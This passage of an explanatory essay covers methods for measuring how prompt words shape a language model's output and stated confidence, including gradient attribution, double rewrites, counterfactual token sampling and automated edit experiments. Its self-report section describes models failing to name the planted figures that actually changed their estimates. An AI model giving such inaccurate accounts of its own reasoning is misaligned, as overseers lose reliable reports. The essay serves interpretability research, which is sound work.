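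The paper proposes three choices of $\mathbf{v}$. One explains the score of a particular next token, and another explains the distribution over all next tokens. The third, Temperature Scope, explains how sharply peaked that distribution is. The paper calls this the model's confidence, but it differs from stated confidence, because a model can be almost certain to write "60" as its stated confidence. For stated confidence, a natural $\mathbf{v}$ would measure the gap between the model's scores for high and low numbers.

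To test the method, Liu and colleagues removed the most influential 5% to 20% of tokens and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. They ran the test on two datasets, using six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The version that explains the whole distribution matched or beat older gradient methods in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though its lead was usually small.

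These gradient scores save a lot of computation, but they are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the stated confidence. They also measure only the effect of tiny changes to the original prompt. If either "seasoned" or "renowned" is enough on its own, a tiny change to one should make little difference while the other is there, so both may get scores near zero, as in the deletion test.

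### What else the edit changes

Even a word that acts alone can get the wrong score, because deleting or masking it can leave unnatural text.

In an example from Goethals and colleagues, OLMo wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, which makes sense. But masking "to", a word with no political meaning, reduced it to 1 of 10. Perhaps masking any word in the headline makes this small model write a different kind of text. A useful control would be to insert underscores between two words without masking any.

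The MExGen researchers tried replacing words with plausible alternatives from BERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, and saw no measurable benefit over deleting the words. However, their tests measured how well the scores identify influential parts of a text, and a method can rank the words correctly by influence while still giving each of them a distorted score.

Replacing a word or sentence also adds something new. In another experiment by Goethals and colleagues, models continued stories from long prompts, and the researchers looked for the prompt sentences responsible for a negative tone. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased those sentences, the average negativity fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31. The random choices included some of the responsible sentences, but the paraphrasing itself probably explains much of the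 drop. Chat models tend to write in a positive tone, as the researchers note, so their paraphrases may be more cheerful than the originals.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to remove this kind of side effect. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and estimates how much an attribute of a reply, such as its length or tone, changes the score. A language model can rewrite the reply to change that attribute, but it tends to change other things too. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes nearly every time, despite instructions to change only the chosen attribute.

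Their solution is to rewrite each text twice:

1. Take a text that has the attribute and ask the rewriter to remove it.
2. Ask the rewriter to put the attribute back into the new version.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewritten versions and ignore the original.
4. For texts that lack the attribute, add it first and then remove it.
5. Average the differences over many texts.

Both versions in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. Let $R$ be the reward and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of text $y$ that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a text $y$ that starts out with the attribute, the difference is

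$$\delta = R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\text{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

To check the method, the researchers chose an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They then added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews got the following scores:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
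| Original ("It wsa great to see …") | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see …") | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see …") | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong as the researchers added spelling mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

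Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute. Second, the reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the side effects and another that depends on everything else, including the attribute. The second assumption rules out interactions between the side effects and the attribute. If a claim of expertise raised confidence only in a well-spelled prompt, the double rewrite would measure its effect in well-spelled prompts, which could be larger than its effect in the prompts people write.

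Nobody seems to have used the method on stated confidence, but it would be easy to do. Suppose a clumsily written prompt that claims expertise gives an average confidence of 93. A rewriter removes the claim, and the average drops to 88. It then puts the claim back, and the average rises to 90. The effect of the claim is 2 points, the difference between the two rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give 5 points, because it would include the 3 points lost by tidying up the prompt. Because the second rewrite might say "experienced" where the original said "seasoned", the method measures the effect of claiming expertise rather than the effect of a particular word.

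### A word or an idea?

These corrections assume that the variable whose effect we measure is well defined. One can object that causal analysis doesn't provide that definition, since it only estimates the effect of one variable on another once someone has defined both. For example, we can't say whether obesity shortens life until someone specifies how weight is to change, because dieting, surgery and illness all reduce weight but have very different effects on survival.

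The objection applies to prompts as well. A researcher can treat "seasoned" as a token, as part of a phrase or as an instance of a broader idea such as expertise. Each choice lets the researcher test some hypotheses but not others, and no formula picks the right one. Smaller units are more precise but not necessarily more meaningful. According to this argument, only people reading examples can judge whether an edit changed what it was supposed to change. Researchers should therefore describe each variable in plain words, have people check a sample of the edits and publish how they did it.

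A word-by-word test escapes this objection if the text edit is well defined and the researcher claims nothing beyond the effect of that edit. For example, a researcher might claim that deleting "seasoned" from a certain prompt lowers a certain model's average stated confidence by 2 points. Anyone with access to the same model and settings can repeat the edit exactly, without deciding what "seasoned" means. The researcher chose to test that word and to report an average, but those choices only determine which question is being asked, and the answer is as objective as any other measurement.

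Few people want to know only that. They want to know whether claims of expertise make models overconfident, and there the objection has real force. Suppose we add four different phrases to "You are a geographer" and measure each effect so precisely that no noise remains:

| Phrase | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|
| seasoned | +2 |
| veteran | +2 |
| award-winning | +6 |
| with 30 years of experience | −1 |

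The average is 2.25 points, but it depends on which phrases are included. It drops to 1 without "award-winning", which some would call a claim of fame rather than expertise. If we treat the four phrases as a random sample of all the ways to claim expertise, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −2.3 to 6.8, so we can't tell from these data whether the idea of expertise raises confidence. Answering that would take more phrases rather than more runs, and someone has to decide which phrases count as claims of expertise.

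When we change an idea instead of a word, we get a distribution of effects rather than a single number, and we replace an edit that everyone can reproduce exactly with a definition that people can dispute. Reber and colleagues call ambiguity about interventions unavoidable. They note that an instruction to make a reply more helpful measures something different from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until it produces the intended change.

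An experiment can still count against the choice. If expertise is what matters, phrases that express the same expertise should have similar effects. Goethals and colleagues ran a similar test with their headlines. They took 100 new headlines full of the words that their search had most often identified as causes of right-leaning articles, and OLMo wrote right-leaning articles from them 49.8% of the time. When they replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the figure fell to 31.4%. This suggests that the wording mattered as well as the meaning, although they didn't replace other words for comparison. The test also depends on someone's judgement that "legal case" means the same as "lawsuit".

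### How stable are the estimates?

The same choices affect mediation analysis inside a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the results change when researchers change the inputs or the method. They used GPT-2 and two versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. Their results concern connections between internal components, not words in a prompt, and none of the tasks involved stated confidence.

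When the exact indirect effect through each connection in GPT-2 was calculated separately for each input, its standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean. A connection that matters a lot for one sentence may therefore matter much less for another. With a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Researchers usually average such effects over a dataset and keep the most important connections, which they call a circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. When they drew new samples from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.56, which means two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The average was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.79 when they generated new examples of the same kind.

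The choice of contrast mattered too. In one Llama model, the researchers replaced activations with either an average over many inputs or the activations from a contrasting prompt. For the task with years, the two resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.57, yet they reproduced the model's output about equally well, failing on 19% and 20% of inputs. A third circuit, for which the researchers also averaged the effects differently, had an overlap of less than 0.09 with the first and also failed on 20%. Quite different sets of components can apparently do the same job, as in the case where either adjective is enough.

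The low overlap may make the underlying effects look less stable than they are. If the standard deviation across inputs is half of the mean, an average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Much of the instability therefore probably comes from the approximation and from the cut-off, which can add or remove a connection when its score changes slightly. On the other two tasks, the Llama circuits failed on about 70% to 80% of inputs, so it isn't surprising that they also disagree with each other.

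Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The same check would suit a ranking of the words that most affect stated confidence. A researcher could repeat the ranking with new questions, paraphrases of the rest of the prompt and different replacement words, and report how often each word stays in the top five.

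## Can word effects explain one particular answer or predict new ones?

Word effects are averages over many runs of prompts that someone has already tried, so even a precise and stable list of them may not answer the questions people have. A user who has just received "The Nile, 95" may want to know why the model wrote 95 in that single run. A developer may want to know what the model will write when the prompt changes to one nobody has tried yet.

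### Why 95 this time?

In the first table of invented runs, the model wrote 95 in 50% of runs with "seasoned" and 35% without it. Suppose the user's 95 came from the prompt with "seasoned". Would the model have written 95 in that same run without the word?

Given only the two percentages, the chance that the user would have seen the same number without the word could be anything from 0% to 70%. It is 0% if every run that gives 95 with the word would have given another number without it, so that the 35% come from the other half of the runs. It is 70% if every run that gives 95 without the word would also give it with the word, because 35 of the 50 runs would then have stayed at 95. More runs won't narrow that range, because each run uses only one of the prompts.

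### Holding the sampling noise fixed

To get a single figure, one has to specify how the program draws its tokens and keep that part the same while changing the prompt. Two groups independently proposed the same way of doing so: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. For each token $t$ with probability $p_t$, the program draws a random number $U_t$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest score:

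$$T = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + U_t)$$

This picks each token with exactly the probability $p_t$, so the model behaves as it did before. But now all the randomness is in the numbers $U_t$, and one can save them, edit the prompt and reuse them. Here is one invented draw, applied to the probabilities from the table (and treating each confidence number as one token):

| Stated confidence | Noise $U_t$ | Score with "seasoned" | Score without "seasoned" |
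|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.2 | −2.10 | −1.41 |
| 90 | 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| 95 | 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.55 |
| 100 | −0.3 | −2.60 | −3.30 |

With this noise, the model writes 95 if the prompt contains "seasoned" and 90 if it doesn't, so the word changed the answer. If the noise for 95 had been 1.5 instead of 0.5, the model would have written 95 with or without the word.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on two open models with 8 billion parameters. In one example, a model had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few tokens. When they reused the original noise, the new story followed the original closely for a while but then ended happily. Fresh randomness can't explain that ending because the noise was the same, even though the name should have been irrelevant to the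 plot. A similarly irrelevant change could alter a confidence number at the end of a long reasoning text.

If nobody saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise that could have produced the text, by requiring that the token the model wrote had the highest score at each step. They used this method to study changes to a model rather than to a prompt. For example, they edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then used the sampled noise to regenerate 75 of its earlier sentences about the Louvre in Paris. About 55% of the new versions mentioned Rome. Other details changed too, such as the museum's founding date, which moved from 1308 to 1108. The method needs the model's score for every token, which rules out most commercial models.

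### Is there a correct answer about a single run?

When we apply the backward method to the user's 95 and average over all the noise that could have produced it, we find that the model would still have written 95 without "seasoned" in 69% of cases. But this figure depends on the Gumbel method. A program can also draw tokens by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, and drawing a single random number. With "seasoned", the segment for 95 runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Without it, the segment runs from 0.6 to 0.95. If we hold the random number fixed and remove the word, the model still writes 95 only if the number was between 0.6 and 0.9, which is true in 60% of the cases where it wrote 95 with the word. The two programs give different percentages for this run even though they would produce the same distribution of replies to every prompt.

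Beckers argues that we should want neither figure. A language model is supposed to draw its tokens at random, and how a particular program imitates randomness is not part of the model. Some programs start their random numbers from the time of day. If we treated that as part of the model, what it would have written without a given word might depend on when we ran it. On Beckers's account, one run's answer of 95 carries no information about what a run on another prompt would have given, so we just run the model without "seasoned".

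The accounts give quite different answers for the user's 95 (rounded):

| What we assume about the run without "seasoned" | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 14% | 18% | 69% | 0% |
| Same single random number | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Fresh draw (Beckers) | 20% | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| Fresh draw, limited to "stable" values | 21% | 42% | 37% | 0% |

The last row concerns counterfactual stability, the main reason both groups give for using Gumbel noise. Under this property, the observed token can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own. Removing "seasoned" multiplies the probability of 95 by 0.7 and that of 100 by 0.5, so a 95 can't turn into a 100. Beckers shows that this rule can be imposed directly by excluding the forbidden values from a fresh draw. In our example, that raises the figure for 95 only from 35% to 37%. Nearly all of the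 remaining rise to 69% comes from the Gumbel method itself, not from the property meant to justify it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that the method always makes the observed token more probable.

Stability can also have odd results. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under both prompts, and writes 1. Stability implies that it would certainly have written 1 under the other prompt too. Beckers points out that this preference for similar outputs suits some purposes but not explanation, where the goal is to find a small edit that leads to a very different output. Chatzi's and Ravfogel's groups both accept that stability isn't always appropriate.

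Beckers's account seems better for stated confidence. If a company saved its random numbers, it could replay the user's run without "seasoned" and truthfully report what its program would have written, but the result would apply only to that program and that draw. Other people can check the explanation that "seasoned" raised the chance of 95 from 35% to 50% and that the rest was luck.

Using the same fixed noise for both prompts still reduces the number of runs needed, because much of the random variation cancels out. The averages are correct whichever method the program uses. In the invented table, detecting the 1.75-point effect of "seasoned" with 80% power takes about 85 runs of each prompt with independent noise, but about 15 if each pair of runs shares one random number. This works only while the two replies stay aligned. Once one says "The Nile River" and the other "The Nile", the same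 noise falls on different tokens.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A developer needs to know how the model will respond to new prompts rather than what happened in one run, so the natural test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Word effects concern counterfactual simulation, which means seeing an input and its output, then predicting what happens when someone changes the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, which means predicting the output for a given input.

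The largest test of this sort comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, who built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE looks for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for the cause:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, with 30 responses per prompt.
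2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behaviour in a single response.
3. The same model acts as an investigator and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

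In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, usually by treating `max` as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

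This is also a real example of words acting together. Replacing only `max` cut the error rate from 87% to 17%, and replacing only `min` cut it to 7%. Scoring each name separately would attribute drops of 70 and 80 percentage points to them, but replacing both lowers the error rate by only about 83 points. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually do still left the error rate at 73%.

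Karvonen and colleagues base their labels on the measured results of the edits rather than on the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these results into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between. This makes the labels reliable with only 30 responses, but it limits the test to big effects. In our invented table, "seasoned" raises the share of replies at 95 or above by 20 points, so it would be left out.

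### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues gave the claims to a second model, the predictor, which saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, the predictor could also call a tool up to five times to read the first model's activations. The tools were an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in a few sentences; and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into features with short labels. All three had helped in earlier tests where an investigator had to uncover an unusual behaviour that researchers had trained into a model.

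None of them helped here. These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different predictors:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

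The tools corrected some of the predictors' wrong guesses but led them astray in other cases, and overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one conversation, a user asked, without naming a channel, what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without those descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

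The tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The autoencoder's output included that link for 3 of 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour.

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this result. Anyone who can run the model can also run the edit, so predicting its outcome has no practical value. The test stands in for cases that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested, and success in those cases may depend on other things. The behaviours were also fairly simple, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations. People also often use the tools to find out what a model believed, which isn't directly about edits.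 Still, they conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

The test also excluded activation patching and steering, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against the studies that altered activations to find where models form stated confidence. But it is a reason not to conclude that the word "seasoned" raised the number just because an activation near it has a description such as "expertise, authority".

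### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They showed each model its own conversations with one claim at a time, using roughly 40,000 claims per model. On new investigations, both trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

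The skill carried over to a task that wasn't in the training, where the model has to say whether removing a hint from the prompt would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes nearly every time. Afterwards, when the hint was the user's opinion, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. It was worse at telling these cases apart when the hints were in exam questions (83% and 53%). The larger model rarely said yes, even after training.

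To test whether a model learns this by examining itself, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, which suggests that they learned general patterns in how models respond to edits. An earlier study by another group found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only for hints, and Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ.

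Training the models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well than training them to judge a given edit. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Asking the model which words mattered

The MExGen tests showed that asking a model which words mattered takes little compute but can't yet replace testing them. The model's reply also depends heavily on how one asks.

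*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published study, gave two Claude models 30 estimation problems with a misleading figure in the prompt, such as "Some sources estimate the population of Senegal at 54 million" (it is about 18 million). When asked to list anything that *could* bias their estimate, the models named the figure in nearly every reply. When asked to list what *actually changed* it, they named the figure in 8.9% of replies if they wrote the list before the estimate and 5.0% if they wrote it afterwards.

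Both replies can be correct, because the "could" question is about the prompt and only the "did" question is about the model's answer. One problem was to estimate the length of the Nile, and the prompt suggested 2,200 km, which is far too low. The model replied that this figure could bias estimates downwards, which is true in general, although its own typical estimate hadn't moved.

The replies to the "did" question contained some information. In the 24 runs where the estimate was at least 15% closer to the planted figure than the model's usual estimate, the model named the figure 42% of the time, compared with 4.5% in the other 336 runs. But this evidence is thin, because the figure had a clear effect in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and problem, and in 7 of those the model's typical estimate repeated the planted figure. The study also scored the "did" replies more strictly than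 the "could" replies. When it rescored 60 of the "did" replies with the looser rule, between 42% and 79% counted as naming the figure, depending on the group, and the rate was no higher where the figure had mattered. So the wording of the question changed what the models wrote, but some of the drop is due to the scoring.

The CHIVE experiments found a similar contrast. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. When asked an open question about why it had given its answer, it mentioned the hint in at most 9% of the cases where the hint had mattered. Neither reply helps much in distinguishing hints that affected the answer from hints that didn't.

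A workshop paper, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), makes a more basic objection. It argues that a question about what a model would have done under some change is well posed only if that change, rather than the rest of the prompt, determines the answer. The researchers steered the activations of three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm. They then asked each unsteered model what it would have said under, for example, joy, while the prompt contained answers produced under anger. In all three models, the reports moved towards the anger-like answers. The shift was small compared with the effect of real steering, and it disappeared when the model first had to identify correctly which emotion the answers in the prompt came from. A report that looks accurate under one prompt may therefore only reflect the evidence in that prompt.

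These reports were about altered activations rather than words, and the model giving them had never been in the steered state. But a model asked what it would have written without "seasoned" is in much the same position, because it has only processed the prompt with that word. A researcher can check its answer by deleting the word and running the prompt again.

That suggests using the model's reply as a source of hypotheses. Larger models are better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own classification of it, and each doubling of model size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. The suggested words need to be tested in a new conversation because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out, seeing its earlier answer may bias the model. If a model suggests five words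 out of 40, testing only those five avoids most of the calls but misses any influential word the model didn't suggest.

### What does a list of word effects explain?

A list of word effects shows how the output changes with small changes to the wording of one prompt. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which measures influence by removing one piece of information and sampling the answer again, states, "Influence measures dependence, not internal reliance." If a document supports an answer the model would have given anyway, removing the document won't change the answer, even if the model drew on it.

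The list also doesn't describe a mechanism. Renaming `max` and `min` showed that the names cause Gemma's error, but not which components turn the names into a wrong range or what in training led to the error. Gemma may have seen many functions in which `max` was the upper limit, but testing that guess would require changing the training data, or at least tracing the error to particular texts, as Xia tried to do for confidence numbers.

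Suppose, as before, that "seasoned" raises confidence by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between questions. Even if we knew both figures exactly and the effects followed a bell curve, the word would lower confidence on about a quarter of new questions of the same kind. Predicting a rise of 4 points for each question would typically be off by 6 points, while predicting no effect would be off by about 7. Prediction gets harder as prompts move away from the ones tested. An average measured on questions about rivers could be quite wrong for questions about tax law, or for a prompt that already contains "renowned".

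A researcher can use CHIVE's test to find out how far a list of word effects generalizes. The researcher would measure the effects on some questions, write down predictions for others, including some on different subjects, and only then run the edits. If the predictions do no better than assuming that no word has an effect, the list describes only the prompts that produced it.
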